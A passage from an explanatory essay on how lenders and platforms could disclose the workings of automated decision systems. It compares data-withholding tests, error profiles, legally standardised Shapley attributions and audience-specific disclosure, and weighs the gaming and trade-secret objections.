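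A decision system's aim can matter more to an applicant than any input feature. Fernández-Loría and colleagues described a lender that combines a model's estimate of default risk with the expected profit, so it may approve a fairly risky applicant at a high interest rate and refuse a safer one at a low rate. The disclosure "We use a model that predicts missed payments" would be true of this lender but misleading about its decisions. An attribution method applied only to the risk model would miss the interest rate.

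Cofone and Strandburg also acknowledge that general descriptions have weaknesses. An employer can say that its hiring software follows a principle of fairness while training it on records that heavily favour one group. They cite research that found AI disclosures under the GDPR were often vague, incomplete or impossible to act on. Even a precise list of inputs may include some that don't affect the decision.

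### Report how the system behaves

A company can find out what a network uses by withholding a category of data and counting how many outcomes change. Suppose a lender does this for its last 10,000 applications. These figures are invented:

| Data withheld | Refusals that become approvals | Approvals that become refusals | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 240 | 160 | 400 (4%) |
| Number of late accounts | 70 | 50 | 120 (1.2%) |
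| Amount overdue | 60 | 40 | 100 (1%) |
| Both late-payment records | 650 | 550 | 1,200 (12%) |

The lender could publish the first row as a sentence: "Without postcodes, we would have decided 400 of 10,000 applications differently, approving 240 more people and refusing 160 more." Such a statement can be true of any network, however many factors it has and however they interact. To make it, the lender only needs to name a category of data, give a date and say how it withheld the data.

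A blank in an applicant's record can itself be informative. If the lender replaced a missing card balance with zero, the model would treat the applicant as someone with no card debt. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by averaging over the balances, limits and card use of people whose other records match the applicant's. They also prefer training a second model without the category to giving the first model blanks. The second model shows what the lender could predict without the data, but the count in the table is for the model the lender actually uses.

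The table also shows why a company shouldn't withhold only one category at a time. Postcode seems to matter more than either late-payment record, but the two records largely duplicate each other, so withholding one has little effect if the model still has the other. Sudjianto and Burakov proved that when two categories are exact duplicates, withholding either one alone has no effect, even if the information they share is important. A company could exploit this by splitting sensitive data into overlapping categories and truthfully reporting that each one makes almost no difference.

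The postcode sentence also doesn't identify the 400 people or show whether the changed decisions would have been better. It leaves out everyone whose score moved without crossing the cutoff. For example, an applicant whose postcode moved her score halfway to a refusal isn't counted if her other problems were enough to refuse her anyway.

Such tests can also miss discrimination. Withholding applicants' sex might not change any decisions if the network can infer it from other data. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want companies to publish how outcomes differ between groups, along with what they call an *error profile*. A lender's error profile would show, for each group, how often it refuses people who would have repaid and approves people who then default. If one group has far more mistaken refusals, the lender would have to justify the difference or disclose more.

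Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so figures from approved applicants alone can be far off. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier lending policy approved 69% of applicants, and 3.3% of those people defaulted, compared with 8.7% of all applicants. Cofone and Strandburg respond to this problem by arguing that a company can always report its approval rates by group, and that being unable to produce even an estimated error profile is itself a bad sign. Their first point is stronger because approval rates can be observed directly. But a gap between groups can have several causes, so it justifies investigation without proving discrimination.

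### Fix the attribution method by law

Legislators could keep the familiar list of reasons but specify how companies must calculate it. A rule could require, for example, Shapley values for named groups of features, on the log-odds scale, averaged over 50 randomly chosen people who narrowly passed. With six groups, a lender would need about 3,200 runs of its model per refusal, which takes little computing time for most credit models.

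Someone would have to choose the method. In April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods against several articles of the act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, divided by 5, and averaged the results with weights that reflected how strongly they thought each article required the property. These are some of the results for Article 86, including two that follow from their published ratings and formula (LIME and DiCE):

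| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactual explanations) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first, even when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. But the ratings are expert judgements based on published research, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one. They warned that the scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another and don't prove legal compliance. They also left out models that are interpretable by design, so the ranking can't show whether a lender should explain its network or replace it with one of those models.

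SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to accept, given its errors in Katakam's tests on interactions. The top rating applies only to exact Shapley values, but even those depend on the reference point, which the ranking doesn't specify.

A rule that specified the reference point would make the reasons precise and comparable between lenders. To use invented numbers, a lender could report that late payments accounted for 1.2 of the 1.8 log-odds separating the applicant from 50 randomly chosen people who narrowly passed, and that the figure ranged from 1.0 to 1.4 when the lender repeated the calculation with other random groups of 50. That range would only reflect variation from random sampling. Comparing the applicant with similar people who narrowly passed, instead of random ones, can change the leading reason.

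Governments already use conventions of this kind, such as the agreed basket of goods behind an official inflation rate, which is useful because everyone uses the same basket. Likewise, a standard attribution would be true as long as the notice stated the comparison. The list would be short because the law set a maximum length, and the factors would look separable because the formula divides up joint effects, so neither feature would be evidence that the network itself has a few separate factors. An applicant would still need a counterfactual explanation to find out whether fixing her late payments would get her the loan.

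### Who receives the disclosure, and why

Much of the disagreement about these options comes from treating disclosure as a single text for everyone. Cofone and Strandburg argue that what is disclosed should depend on who will read it and what they will use it for. Applicants want to challenge or change a decision, the public wants to know whether the system works well, and competitors want to copy it or build something better. Auditors and regulators can receive details that would be useless to most people or risky to publish.

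| Disclosure | Purpose it suits best | Trade secrets at risk | Main route for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Contesting an error or improving an application | The whole model, if published | Applicants aim for the exact cutoff |
| Counterfactual explanations | The same, without replacing the model | Little in each notice, more if a rival collects many | Applicants make cosmetic changes; companies pick the least awkward explanation |
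| Aim, data and design | Predicting a ranking in general terms | Little, unless it includes exact numbers | Authors tailor their posts; companies stay vague |
| Measured behaviour | Detecting discrimination | Very little | Companies choose convenient categories |
| Standard attribution | Detecting discrimination, by comparing reasons across many refusals | A few factors per refusal | Companies train models to look harmless under the standard method |

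Companies often defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg count something as gaming only if it gets a person an outcome they don't deserve. Paying off card debt isn't gaming, because it makes an applicant a safer borrower. Moving the debt to her husband's card for a week is gaming, because she is as risky a borrower as before. People also can't game facts they can't change, such as the age of their oldest account.

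In their view, the risk of gaming depends on how accurate the system is. A system that makes hardly any mistakes probably uses criteria so closely tied to what the company cares about that they are difficult to fake. If it makes a great many mistakes, there is little accuracy to protect, and people who learn the criteria may correct mistakes as often as they cause them. Gaming is therefore a serious concern mainly for moderately accurate systems. A lender that already approves many people who default deserves particular suspicion if it says that disclosure would let bad borrowers through.

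This argument applies better to credit than to feeds. A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers repaid, but there is no agreed correct order for posts, so a feed's mistakes are hard to count. Authors can also change their posts within minutes. X's published action weights help people predict its rankings, but anyone looking for attention can also use them to see how much a reply is worth.

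Trade secrets are a weaker objection than companies suggest, because companies can show details to a regulator without revealing them to competitors. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already provides for companies to give disputed secrets to an authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A platform could publish its aim and how likes, replies and shares rank in importance, but give the exact weights only to a regulator. The regulator could also require the platform to run its model without people's past replies and report how many of the top posts in their feeds change.
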